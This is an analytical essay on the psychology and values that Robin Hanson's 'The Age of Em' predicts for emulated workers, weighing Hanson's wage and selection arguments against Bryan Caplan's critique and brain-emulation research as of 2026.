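# The Predicted Psychology and Values of Emulated Workers in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em

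## What is an em, and what kind of economy is it supposed to live in?

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) forecasts a society in which computer emulations of human brains, which Hanson calls "ems", do nearly all the work. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who earlier spent nine years as a research programmer. He describes the ems' cities, cooling pipes, law and politics, but much of the book is about what sort of people they would be, what they would value, how hard they would work and whether they would like it. He relies on an argument about wages for nearly all of these psychological forecasts.

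To make an em, engineers would scan a particular person's brain, record what cells it contains and how they connect, and build a computer model that passes signals in the same pattern. If the scan and the cell models are good enough, the em responds to what it sees and hears much as the person would, so it can hold a conversation and do a job. The scanned person is called the em's original.

In a recorded talk on the book, Hanson compares brain emulation to moving old software onto a new machine. A programmer can study the program and rewrite it, or write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one. With an emulator, the program runs even if nobody knows how it works. Emulating a brain would take cheap parallel computers, very detailed scans and a working model of each type of brain cell, and Hanson guesses that all three could be ready within about a century. The new em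 would remember being the human who was scanned and would need persuading that it no longer was. Hanson deliberately ignores whether the em would be conscious or the same person, though he finds both questions fascinating.

Hanson wrote about ems two decades before the book. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay for the magazine *Extropy*, he called them "uploads" and predicted falling wages, selection for people willing to work for little, and a more relaxed attitude to the death of a copy. A later paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, developed a related idea using a growth model in which machines first raise human wages by complementing human labour, then can lower them by replacing it. Oxford University Press published the book in June 2016. The revised paperback of June 2018 has four new sections, 18 per cent more text and 42 per cent more citations.

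### Copies, clans, spurs and speed

Because an em is software, anyone with the file and some spare hardware can copy it. The copy starts with the same memories, skills and temperament, and diverges from there. Hanson said in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that if you train one em as a lawyer, you can have a billion good lawyers. All the copies of one original, including copies of copies, form a clan. If the original was called John, John the plumber and John the accountant both belong to the John clan.

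A spur is a copy of an em made for a task of a few hours, after which it ends or retires to a much slower speed. For example, an em with a form to hand in might create a spur to stand in the queue. Spurs are cheaper because they don't need hardware for rest. An em who works eight hours and rests for sixteen needs hardware for all twenty-four, so a spur that works eight hours and stops needs a third as much per hour worked. If the working day is twelve hours, which is roughly what Hanson expects, the spur still needs only half as much. What the spur learns is wasted, but Hanson thinks the saving is large enough that spurs would do most of the work.

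An em who uses spurs also remembers only a fraction of the work its copies do. In his talk, Hanson gives the example of a plumber who remembers working two hours a day for twenty years, but each morning a thousand copies went out, each did a two-hour job, and only one continued to the next day. Together, the plumber and the copies lived through 2,022 hours each day and spent 2,000 of them plumbing.

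Ems can also run at different speeds. Subjective time, the time an em experiences, passes faster or slower than clock time depending on how fast the hardware runs the model. A "kilo-em" runs at a thousand times human speed, so it gets through a forty-hour working week in about two and a half minutes. Hanson assumes that hardware cost is roughly proportional to speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. An em that retires and slows to a hundredth of its working speed therefore needs about a hundredth of the money.

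Hanson expects the typical em to be a kilo-em, which runs at a thousand times human speed. Much faster ems would notice signal delays across a city; even kilo-ems need to be within 15 kilometres of one another to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Much slower ems would see their jobs change in mid-career, because the em economy might double in size every month or so. To a kilo-em, a month feels like 83 years, close to the subjective century that Hanson allows for a career, so its world would seem rather stable even though it would look frantic from outside.

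The whole era might last only a year or two of clock time before something else replaces it, and Hanson does not claim to know what. To its inhabitants, it would feel like millennia. How many depends on how fast ems run, which the book's chapter *Variations* puts at about a thousand times human speed, give or take a factor of four. Two years could feel like anything from 500 to 8,000.

### What Hanson assumes

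Ems could live in many kinds of society. Hanson makes simplifying assumptions to arrive at one of them, and three of those assumptions shape the psychology he predicts for ems.

Hanson assumes that engineers will be able to copy brains long before they understand them. In the talk, he treats ems as black boxes. You can turn one on or off, copy it, erase it, or run it fast or slow, but you cannot do anything else to it, such as move a memory from one mind to another. This is why he thinks human psychology applies to ems. If you cannot redesign the workers, you get different ones mainly by choosing different people to copy.

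The one exception is the tweak, a small adjustment to an emulated brain made without understanding or redesigning the whole. The 1994 essay mentions the equivalent of psychoactive drugs, tried repeatedly on copies that start from an identical state. Hanson allows for a limited set of useful tweaks that improve a worker without producing a new kind of mind, though how long that limit would hold under competition is disputable.

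Next, Hanson assumes competitive and lightly regulated markets, with many buyers and sellers and nobody in charge, so the outcome can be one that nobody wanted. Economists would call the end point a competitive equilibrium, in which no firm, clan or worker can gain by changing what it does, because rivals have already driven out the less productive arrangements. Hanson told io9 that he assumes little regulation partly because that case is easier to analyse. He also thinks that if most places were slow to admit the first ems, the em economy would grow in the few places that were quick, and those would soon dominate. A world government that inspected everybody's computers could stop this, but he doubts that one would exist in time.

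Finally, the scenario requires that no other kind of human-level AI has arrived yet. If ordinary software could do a lawyer's work more cheaply, nobody would pay to run an emulated lawyer. Hanson supposes that when ems appear, the rest of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities. He bases this on informally asking veteran researchers how far their own subfield had come in twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human abilities, which implies two to four centuries for the whole distance. That estimate predates the large language models of the 2020s. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a blog review of the book, said the most uncertain part of the scenario was its assumption that human-level intelligence would stay hard to understand.

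### Why cheap copying pushes wages down

Employers today want more good lawyers than there are. It takes decades to raise and train another one, so their pay stays high. Ems remove the delay, and the 1994 essay uses a single example to describe what happens next.

Suppose an upload who works as a contract lawyer doesn't much care whether the world contains more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, who would start from scratch while she kept her job, her spouse and her favourite painting. She might reasonably agree if she thinks the copy would find life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard. If wages are comfortably above that minimum, the copy can borrow the money for its own hardware, repay it out of earnings, and still be glad to exist.

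The same reasoning applies to a second copy and to a thousandth. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage a little, and she has no reason to stop copying herself until the wage reaches her minimum. Even if most uploads find this repellent, some may accept it. If those who do are too numerous to conspire to hold wages up, the price of legal work drops to the lowest wage that any of them will take. Lawyers who want more lose their clients. There are then more contract lawyers than before, and a large share of them are copies of one woman.

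Where does the fall stop? Hanson gave io9 three components of the final wage, which one can write as

wage ≈ H + T/n + c

where H is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one em, T is the cost of training an em for the job, n is the number of copies that share that training, and c is whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. With a million copies, T/n is close to nothing. The extra payoff c should shrink as more good candidates turn up for each kind of work. H is left, and the result is what Hanson means by a near-subsistence wage: pay that barely covers the hardware, energy and other support an em needs to exist.

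Hanson estimates that almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of that cost by the time 1,000 humans have been scanned and 1,000 useful tweaks are available. The two numbers presumably matter because an em with no close rival could demand higher wages, and such ems become rarer as the pool of people and tweaks grows. A good part of the margin above subsistence pays for rest, since an em who works twelve hours in twenty-four has to earn twice the hourly hardware cost while working just to cover its hours off.

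The economist Bryan Caplan, who is sharply critical of other parts of the book, praised this argument in an Econlib post on the day of release. In his view, the Malthusian model, in which population outgrows output until wages fall to subsistence, has failed for centuries to describe biological humans but "finally comes into its own" once minds can be copied like software. The passage he quotes from the book attaches two conditions, that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs and that ems have not organised to avoid competing with each other.

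The first condition looks more doubtful, since few people who would make productive ems would accept subsistence pay today. Hanson conceded this in 1994, but argued that the em population would not stay typical. People who decline to copy at low wages would leave few copies, while those who accept would leave many, and lenders looking for safe borrowers would seek out those who accept. Low wages would therefore select for people who value life even when it is hard, and the supply of such people would keep wages low.

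Skill also stops earning a premium. If the best lawyer can be copied as easily as anyone else, the best lawyers are as plentiful as janitors and cost about the same, so employers hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now. Wages become more equal, although wealth need not. Ordinary humans drop out of the labour market entirely. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for a digital-economy group at MIT, Hanson argues that ems are so similar to humans that an em that beats them at some jobs probably beats them at most, which leaves humans no niche. Humans would have to live on what they own, in an economy that doubles every month.

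### What being poor would mean

An em on this wage has little to spare and cannot stop working without slowing down. This is poverty in the economist's sense, and Hanson points out that most humans before the industrial era and nearly all animals ever have lived in it. Em poverty lacks most of what made theirs miserable. In virtual reality, an em need never feel hunger, pain, sickness, grime or physical exhaustion, or fear unexpected death. A beautiful room and a healthy-looking body cost very little compared with running the em's brain. Time is expensive because every subjective hour, idle or busy, uses hardware that someone has to pay for.

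### The forecast traits

From this economy Hanson derives a portrait of the typical em. Compared with people now, ems would tend to be:

- as able and driven as Olympic gold medallists, billionaires and heads of state, and fond of work to the point of workaholism
- smart, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted and gritty, low in neuroticism, and early risers
- married and religious, with what he calls farmer values (honour, order, hierarchy, hard work) in place of a taste for leisure and variety
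- more trusting of their clan than people are of their families or even an identical twin
- untroubled when a spur ends, which they would see as a stretch of work they will not remember
- fifty or more in subjective years, and reasonably happy

Hanson supports these claims in different ways. He infers most of the personality traits from how productive people differ from others today, and expects that selecting ems for productivity, the value of an em's work per unit of the cost of running it, would produce the same differences. He predicts farmer values because ems would be poor, on the theory that wealth let people drift away from those values. He predicts calm about spurs because ems who could not bear to end would lose work to ems who could.

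Hanson describes his conclusions as "educated and often weak guesses" and presents the scenario as a baseline from which the real future would probably differ in stranger ways. Caplan thought the book's tone was much more confident than that, and complained on Econlib of claims that "range from speculative to insane". According to the interviewer at Singularity Weblog, Hanson put the odds of the scenario at 1 in 1,000. If that figure covers the whole scenario in all its detail, the individual predictions could still be much more likely. For example, ten independent guesses, each with a 50% chance of being right, would all come true about once in a thousand times.

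## Can social science forecast the minds of people who do not exist yet?

Ems do not exist yet, so Hanson has to work out what they would be like from what social scientists know about people. Many people accept that one can sometimes foresee a technology but doubt that anyone can foresee its effects on society. Hanson disagrees, and says he wrote the book partly to prove them wrong.

### The method

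In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Hanson describes splitting the future into scenarios, defining each by a few assumptions, and predicting only what follows from them. The defining assumption of *The Age of Em* is that brain emulations are cheap to make.

Next he assumes competitive equilibrium, so that he can ask which workers and firms would win instead of which ones ems would prefer. This lets him use economics to predict psychology. If calm ems do better work than anxious ones, the typical em is calm, whatever anyone intended. On The Not Unreasonable Podcast, Hanson described game theory as one part of the wider subject of competition, which organisms have engaged in for billions of years.

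Hanson then applies findings that specialists already accept. He tries not to be creative or contrarian, except in exploring an unusual question in such detail. He starts with physics and engineering, where theory is strong, moves on to economics and business, and finishes with sociology and psychology, which rely more on data. Bayesian Investor described the results as fairly ordinary answers from standard but often obscure literature. Obscure findings may not be widely accepted, because researchers can publish and cite a finding that most specialists have no opinion on.

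According to the chapter summaries on the book's website, Hanson settles open questions by assuming either the most likely answer or a simple one that makes further analysis easier. His assumption of light regulation is at least partly a simplification, yet the predicted fall in wages depends on it, and most of the predicted psychology depends on the fall in wages.

### Four ways to infer a trait

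Hanson gets conscientiousness from selection, because employers would copy productive people, who tend to be conscientious.

He gets religion from poverty. People in poor nations put more weight on tradition, faith and hard work than people in rich ones.

Hanson expects ems to prefer peace to excitement because of their age. Most ems would be close to the subjective age at which they do their job best, which he puts somewhere between 50 and a few centuries, and older people today are calmer than younger ones.

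Hanson concludes that ems would be more grateful to exist than we are and would accept their place in the world more readily. His reason is that most ems would exist because an earlier version of them agreed to make a copy for some purpose, and the copy would remember agreeing. Of his inferences, this one has the least human evidence behind it, because no person has ever been copied.

The four can also conflict. According to the summaries, poverty pushes ems towards more war and age pushes them towards less. Hanson has no common scale for weighing one against the other, so he has to use his judgement.

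### How far human evidence stretches

Some findings about humans should carry over well to emulations. In a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's review of the book on Slate Star Codex, Hanson cites research on mental fatigue which found that working lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute and resting restores it at about 1 per cent a minute. To keep performance level, a worker must therefore rest for roughly a tenth of the day, with a break every hour or two, and Hanson infers that many spurs would last about an hour. If this fatigue comes from the brain and not from the rest of the body, a faithful emulation should tire at the same rate.

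Other findings must be extrapolated much further. Nobody has studied workers aged 200, so no human data support the upper end of Hanson's range for peak productivity. The thousand best workers out of billions are also far more extreme than the people in ordinary personality studies, and a correlation that holds across the middle of a population can weaken at the top. Hanson limits the problem by assuming that almost all ems would stay near the range of human variation, but familiar traits could still occur in new combinations and circumstances.

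A correlation may depend on people's circumstances. Productive people today are more likely to be married, and Hanson expects ems to marry too. At least two explanations would fit this correlation. Steady people may be both good at their jobs and easy to live with, in which case the forecast holds up. Or people with good jobs may marry more because they have money. In that case, copying productive people would not by itself produce married ems, because an em on a near-subsistence wage has very little money.

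### Would em society settle down, and into what?

Hanson's account of our own era gives reason to doubt his assumption that em society would reach an equilibrium. He calls the industrial age a "dreamtime", in which people behave in ways that could not last under selection, because the world now changes faster than culture can adapt. His most dramatic example is low fertility in rich countries. If culture can't keep up with an economy that doubles every fifteen years, it seems even less likely to keep up with an em economy that doubles every month.

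A doubling time of one month would feel like 83 years to a kilo-em, more than five times as long as a doubling takes for us. That is still much closer to our situation than to that of farmers, whose population doubled roughly every thousand years and whose culture, in Hanson's telling, did adapt. Em culture would therefore probably be partly adapted at best.

One of Caplan's objections would help here. He says the global economy will never double in a year, let alone a month, because there are too many political, economic and technological bottlenecks. If he is right, a kilo-em would live through at least a thousand subjective years during each doubling, about as long as farmers had.

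Selection among people could work much faster than cultural change. An employer who finds that one clan does better work can copy its members the same day, without waiting for anyone to raise children or change their mind. Equilibrium therefore seems a fairly safe assumption for traits that ems bring with them, such as conscientiousness, but a less safe one for norms that a community has to build up, such as shared religious practice.

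There may also be several equilibria. Leaving at five looks lazy in an office where everyone stays until nine, but not in one where everyone leaves at five. Both habits can last because no worker in either office gains by being the odd one out.

Hanson's evidence on national values has a similar gap. He bases his forecast of religious ems on the differences in values between poor and rich nations. But values also vary independently of wealth, as between the small-family values of the United States, which emphasize achievement and dominance, and the community values of Russia, which emphasize humility and dependability. Proposed explanations for this variation include rice growing, disease and ancient travel routes. We can't infer which of these sets of values ems would have from the fact that they would be poor, and their values might depend on which places hosted them first.

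People may be stuck with one arrangement even if another is clearly better. Alexander complains that Hanson often expects future people to converge on optimal institutions, including the prediction markets Hanson has promoted for decades. In 1900, the engineer John Watkins predicted on similar grounds that English would lose the letters C, X and Q. English still has them, presumably because anyone who drops a letter while others keep it is misspelling words.

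Uncertainty also builds up along a chain of reasoning. For the argument about religious ems to work, wages must fall to near subsistence, poverty must make people more religious and not merely accompany religion, an em's comfortable sort of poverty must have the same effect, and culture must have time to respond. If each step has an 80% chance of holding and the steps are independent, the chance that all four hold is

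0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

or 41%. If the steps stand or fall together, it could be as high as 80%, and if each fails in different circumstances it could be as low as 20%. The forecast might also come true for some other reason, for example because the first people scanned happened to be devout.

### The record of past forecasts

Hanson argues that long-range forecasting has a better record than people think. In a passage Alexander quotes, he cites a study that scored a thousand published technology forecasts and found them significantly better than chance, even 10 to 25 years ahead. He also cites *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. The book was accurate on population, and a later assessment rated it 80 per cent correct on computers and communication and 50 per cent correct on other technology. Hanson took part in Xanadu, a hypertext project whose members, he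 says, anticipated many key aspects of the web. He relies on Watkins for a forecast that reached a century ahead.

Alexander judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins foresaw telephones that could call anywhere in the world and cameras that could send pictures across it. He also expected strawberries as large as apples, shopping delivered by pneumatic tube, and the eradication of all animals and insects. In one of his few predictions about attitudes, he said people would regard anyone unable to walk ten miles at a stretch as a weakling. Alexander adds that Hanson's other examples look only 10 to 30 years ahead, and that most are simple numerical estimates.

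This is reasonable evidence that people can forecast devices and quantities over a few decades, but very little evidence that they can forecast character or values. Hanson's task is easier in one respect, because he only has to be right about what would follow from the technology, not about when or even whether it arrives. But because his forecasts are conditional, nobody can check them unless ems arrive.

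Hanson's stated confidence is modest. He expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent when he does not take them as given. If the analysis is useless wherever the assumptions fail, he seems to give them roughly a one-in-three chance. That is far higher than the 1 in 1,000 an interviewer attributed to him, though being useful is a much lower bar than being right in every detail.

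### Caplan's five pages

We have no ems to observe, but we can at least ask whether another expert would draw the same conclusions from the same premises. Hanson proposed a standard of this kind in *My Questions For Bryan*, where he asked Caplan to imagine tenured social scientists applying widely accepted theory to ems, as he had, and to rank him against them. Caplan (2016) put Hanson at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at the 99th or higher for the number of forecasts.

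The low mark came mostly from one disagreement. Caplan thinks employers would copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and treat the copies as slaves. If so, he said, at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details are wrong. Caplan is enthusiastic about futurism informed by social science, but he finds it silly to discuss the love lives or religion of ems like these.

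Hanson doubted that so much depended on docility and challenged Caplan to check five random pages. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan drew pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336, from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and responded to 23 quoted passages. For instance, Hanson suggests that ems, who never get physically ill and so can't use physical illness as an excuse to escape social pressure, might make more use of temporary mental illness. Caplan replies that robot-like ems would not be inclined to make excuses. He ended up "more inclined to say Robin's only 80% wrong", though he also said he didn't quite know how to score the exercise.

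In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted how often Caplan agreed with him. He set aside one passage that Caplan said he couldn't judge, one where they differed over the meaning of a word, and two that he thought Caplan had misread. Of the remaining 19, he counted 7 agreements and 12 disagreements, which made him 63 per cent wrong by Caplan's judgement. Six of the 12 disagreements came from the premise that ems would be docile. Without that premise, Hanson said, he would be only 31 per cent wrong.

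The 31 per cent figure is a little favourable to him because it counts all six as agreements. Leaving them out gives 6 disagreements in 13, or 46 per cent. Hanson arguably attributed too few disagreements to docility. Caplan's reply about product variety also mentions robot-like ems, and his reply about wealth assumes that humans own the ems. Leaving out those two replies as well gives 4 in 11, or 36 per cent.

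The agreements are also rather weak. Caplan called three of the seven claims he accepted "Very vague, but ok". He accepted a fourth, that the em economy would grow much faster than ours, only by taking "much faster" to mean a few extra percentage points a year.

A sample of 19 is too small to settle the overall percentage. Even if Caplan had judged 19 passages drawn independently from the whole book, the 95% range around 63 per cent would run from about 41 to 81. Passages from the same page tend to share a topic, which widens the range further. His 80 per cent and Hanson's 63 are therefore compatible. The exercise is more useful for showing where the two economists disagree, and in at least half of the cases they disagree about who gets copied.

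Caplan's deeper objection is that Hanson claims to apply standard academic theory, but the whole analysis depends on which people get emulated, and no standard theory covers that. Hanson replied that he couldn't see most of the book's details depending on how robot-like ems were, at least within the usual human range. The details he listed as not depending on this included low wages and fast growth, the effect of speed on career length, city sizes, delays in virtual reality, frequent use of spurs, and cheaper training through copying.

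This is a good defence of the book as a whole but a weaker one of its psychology, because almost everything on the list is economics or engineering. Only the use of spurs requires ems to have a particular attitude, and docile ems would presumably have it too.

Hanson and Caplan agree that competition in an em world would drive a search for the most productive combination of people, tweaks, training and working habits. Hanson argued that the best available evidence should therefore be the most productive people we know of. He had searched the research on productivity and found nothing to suggest that robot-like workers do best in modern jobs, so he asked Caplan for citations.

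This answer gives Hanson a rule for who gets copied, and it makes whether ems would be docile an empirical question. But today's most productive people have careers, salaries and the freedom to leave. Someone who thrives under those conditions may not be the best worker as one of a million copies on a near-subsistence wage, and Hanson has no standard theory that predicts how often the same person would excel in both settings.

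### Would ems arrive first?

All of these forecasts depend on ems arriving before other human-level AI. Alexander thought this unlikely in 2016. He objected that Hanson had set aside surveys in which AI researchers generally expected human-level AI within fifty years, and relied instead on his own informal conversations with veterans. Hanson also didn't seem to have asked any neuroscientists when to expect emulation. Alexander further argued that engineers usually get a machine of their own design working before they can copy the biological version, as when the Wright brothers took inspiration from birds but built an aeroplane that didn't flap its wings.

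Ten years later, Alexander's side of this argument looks much stronger. At the pace Hanson's veterans reported, AI would have come only another 2.5 to 5 per cent of the way to human abilities in the decade since the book. Belkin's *Lena, or the road not taken* discusses a short story in which uploaded people operate vehicles, write reports and translate languages, all of which ordinary software now does. Belkin notes that digital intelligence has come from machine learning rather than brain measurement. Hanson did include faster progress in AI software among his variations, but only briefly.

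Brain emulation has advanced too, though from a much earlier stage. In 2024, researchers finished mapping the neurons and their connections in the brain of an adult female fruit fly. The map, called a connectome, contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal each other. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* also reports a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain.

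In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly, made by connecting a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body. The fly walks, cleans its head and extends its proboscis to feed. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company wants to emulate a mouse within two years.

Calling this an uploaded fly would be a stretch. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains how much the modellers had to assume. The map shows which neurons touch and how many times, but not how strong each signal is or how it changes with learning. In the 2024 brain model that Eon built on, every neuron has the same firing threshold, and the modellers estimated each connection's strength by counting synapses. Researchers tested the model's predictions by activating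 particular neurons in live flies, and confirmed some but not others.

Mammal brains are harder to emulate. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a simulated mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons, running on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. But the team built it from databases of cell types and connections, so it is not a copy of any particular mouse. Nobody yet has a complete mouse connectome.

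The cost of making an emulation may be falling quickly. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that human proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, whose writer also worked on the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), describes a path to a full brain map in about five years for $100 million, and calls a human emulation likely "in the next few decades". A Stanford group wants to build a digital twin of the human brain using data that scientists would collect over five years, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it would be useful or feasible.

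The biggest gap in the science, and one that matters directly for em psychology, is how neurons change over hours and days. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo that its author drafted with help from an AI model, contrasts this with how neurons signal from moment to moment, which scientists understand fairly well. An emulation without the slower changes couldn't learn or form new memories, and might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes, which is too short even for a spur. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might still be coherent, but its emotions and personality would probably drift from the original's, as if it were on long-term medication. Hanson assumes this won't happen when he infers an em's character from the sort of person employers would scan.

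Hanson's scenario could hold even if we don't fully understand the mind, because emulation needs good models of brain cells, not a theory of thought. But if those models require a detailed account of how brains learn, the people who work that out may be able to alter minds much more than the limited tweaks Hanson assumes.

The summary in another copy of the memo gives the mid-2040s as the earliest expert date for human emulation, and says that such dates generally refer to simulating a brain for a few seconds. One emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, more than almost any human lawyer. The memo forecasts human-level AI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, which leaves almost no time for an age of em before then.

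Ems might still arrive after superintelligent AI. According to the memo, such AI could take over most of the research, leaving the physical work of slicing, scanning and testing, and emulation might follow within a few years. But by then software could already be doing the jobs that Hanson expects employers to copy people for. Someone might still make ems to preserve a friend or avoid dying, but they would choose whom to copy for reasons that have little to do with productivity, so there would be no particular reason to expect the ems to be workaholics.

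## Why would most ems be copies of a few hundred people?

If employers choose whom to copy by productivity, they need very few originals. The best human trial lawyer in a city can take only so many cases, so clients who can't get her hire the second best, and even the hundredth best makes a living. But employers can make enough copies of the best em lawyer to take every case, and they can do the same with the best em in any other job.

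### How a small advantage takes the whole market

Suppose an hour of hardware costs 1, whoever's brain runs on it. In that hour an em from clan A makes 1.10 units of something, and an em from clan B makes 1.00. Units sell for 1 each at first, so B just covers its costs and A makes a profit of 0.10 an hour. If anyone may copy A freely, people will keep adding copies while there is profit in it, and the extra output lowers the price until A only breaks even:

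price × 1.10 = 1, so price ≈ 0.91

Clan B now earns 0.91 for an hour that costs 1. It can't cut its living costs, because it spends nearly all its money on hardware, and running slower doesn't help, because its output falls along with its costs. Clan B therefore has to leave the trade, though the same gap between two human colleagues might mean only slightly different pay.

Clan A would do better to limit its numbers. In *Boost For Being Best*, an Overcoming Bias post with draft text for the paperback, Hanson assumes that each clan negotiates wages collectively. Clan A could then charge just under 1.00 a unit, which still leaves B without customers, and keep almost 0.10 an hour. A commenter on Overcoming Bias doubted that this could last. One member of A who would rather work for almost nothing than stop existing could accept lower pay, and copies of that member would undercut the rest of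 the clan. B would still get no work. Hanson replied that clans have to enforce contracts against such undercutting, because those that don't will never recover what they spent on training and marketing.

Hanson estimates how much the best workers differ in productivity by assuming that productivity follows the same log-normal curve as wages today. Out of 10 billion people, the best is on average about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the second best is 0.147 standard deviations behind. He concludes that the best person at a task is four to five times as productive as the median person, but only a little over 3 per cent more productive than the second best and 5 per cent more than the third. These figures are consistent if each standard deviation multiplies productivity by about 1.265, since 1.265^6.4 ≈ 4.5 and 1.265^0.147 ≈ 1.035.

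With gaps this small, the number of clans that could survive in one job depends heavily on how far wages exceed subsistence. Bayesian Investor asked whether the margin would be 50 per cent or 1 per cent, and thought the book hinted at 50. In a reply under the review, a commenter, apparently Hanson, guessed that 10 per cent was typical. On the curve above, if the best clan earns 1 per cent more than it needs, nobody else can match its price and still pay for hardware. With a 10 per cent margin, about ten of the 10 billion people could, and with a 50 per cent margin, about 14,000 could. Hanson notes that most real distributions have thicker tails than this one, which would widen the gaps and reduce these numbers.

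So under the 10 per cent guess, an economy with a single ranking of ability would have ten clans. Hanson's figure of hundreds requires different people to be best at different jobs.

### Superstars on low pay

Economists have studied a milder version of this since Sherwin Rosen's 1981 paper on the economics of superstars, which explains how a slightly better performer can earn many times more than a rival. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) illustrates the idea with authors, who write a book once and can then sell any number of copies. Each success also brings fans who make the next book even more successful.

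Most work can't be recorded and resold. A surgeon, for example, has to perform each operation. The management researchers Aguinis and O'Boyle argue that the internet has loosened some limits on individual performance, such as distance and slow communication, and they describe a growing awareness that a small elite produces most output. Copying would remove the remaining limit, which is that one surgeon can perform only so many operations.

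Today's very unequal results are weaker evidence of unequal ability than they seem. 80,000 Hours points out that citations could be very unequal even if scientific ability is not, because well-known papers attract more citations. This weakens Hanson's argument only slightly, because the best worker's lead can be small as long as it exceeds the slack in wages.

Unlike a famous singer, who gets rich because there is only one of her, each copy of an em star would earn a near-subsistence wage, because the copies would compete with one another or at best share a small premium. The clan as a whole could still collect a large share of all wages in the economy.

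### How few is a few hundred?

Hanson's estimates of how many people most ems would be copied from have varied. In the 1994 essay, he thought billions of copies of "the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost every kind of job if scanning a brain cost far more than copying an upload. In a conference talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) gave a figure of "maybe 300 humans". He told MIT IDE that most ems would be copies of the "best few hundred humans". According to the book's chapter summaries, most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans. These figures look like round guesses, and they measure slightly different things, since a clan's share of wages can be larger than its share of ems. With a trillion ems, 300 clans of equal size would have more than three billion members each, and 1,000 would have a billion each.

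A thousand people out of eight billion is one in eight million. Hanson is describing roughly this degree of rarity when he compares ems with Olympic gold medallists, billionaires and heads of state, since there are around 200 heads of state and a few thousand billionaires. Olympic champions are probably the closest match to the people who would be copied, because they win open contests under common rules, whereas a billionaire may have inherited the money. Champions are also specialists. The best weightlifter would not win a marathon, and Hanson's argument depends on office work being similarly specialised.

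### Who would agree to a scan?

The first scans would destroy the brain. Hanson expects the earliest ems to come from high-income volunteers at the peak of their careers. In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, he says scans of "the most promising young children" would follow soon after.

Established professionals come first, presumably because their copies can start work at once. But brains become less flexible with experience, so someone scanned at 50 has used up part of their capacity to learn, and a young original would have longer to master jobs that no human has ever done. According to *Variations*, the first ems would run at about human speed, so an em child would take as long as any other child to grow up. At a thousand times human speed, fifteen years of growing up would take five and a half days.

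Hanson used to be more doubtful about emulating children. In 1994 he thought early technology probably couldn't model how a child's brain develops, and in 2012 he expected little demand for children because a firm could copy an adult and retrain it. His later view is compatible with low demand, since a handful of children could supply billions of workers, but it requires better brain models. It also raises a problem about consent, because Hanson describes the early originals as volunteers, and a young child can't volunteer for a destructive scan in the way a successful surgeon can.

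People who are already dead might be uploaded before any of them. In a 1999 message to a mailing list, *Re: CRYO: Reanimation options*, Hanson expected the first uploads to be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival. He thought people would be willing to slice up frozen brains before living ones, and that if the scans were thorough, researchers could try many ways of running them without risking the loss of the mind. He also thought copies descended from the first uploads had a good chance of taking a big share of all future wealth. If so, some of the largest clans might descend from early customers of a cryonics company, who weren't chosen for their ability as workers.

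Being among the first to upload is a bad bet for a living person. In *Re: No AI for Nano/No Nano for copyloads*, Hanson (2000) replied to someone who had offered to upload at a 10 per cent chance of success because he feared being left behind. Hanson pointed out that this meant a 90 per cent chance of dying forever, and advised him to get rich and wait. Many able and prudent people would reason the same way, so the first volunteers would tend to be unusually bold, unusually keen to be first, or too ill to have much to lose.

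### Are there enough sane volunteers?

To found a large clan, an original must be willing both to risk a scan and to share the world with a million copies of themselves. Someone might be brave about the scan and then hate having copies. The scan is a single risk, but copying continues for as long as the clan does, and each new copy has to find the arrangement acceptable after it wakes up.

Low wages favour people who are willing to copy themselves. But in 1994 Hanson argued that uploads who made copies just because they liked the idea of having many would be more numerous for a while and then run short of money. Those who copied themselves when a copy was a good investment would do best in the long run.

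RationalWiki's hostile article *Robin Hanson* objects that selection can only work on traits that already exist. Perhaps no human mind is both sane enough to do useful work and willing to copy itself so many times under such conditions.

This is a fair point about selection, but each kind of job needs only one suitable person out of eight billion. Hanson's curve gives an idea of how much productivity employers would lose if few people were willing. If one person in a thousand were willing, regardless of ability, employers would be choosing from 10 million people instead of 10 billion, and the best of them would still be about three and a half times as productive as the median. If only one in a million were willing, the best of those 10,000 would be about two and a half times as productive as the median. More able people who refused could keep working themselves, but each would be only one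 worker in an economy of billions.

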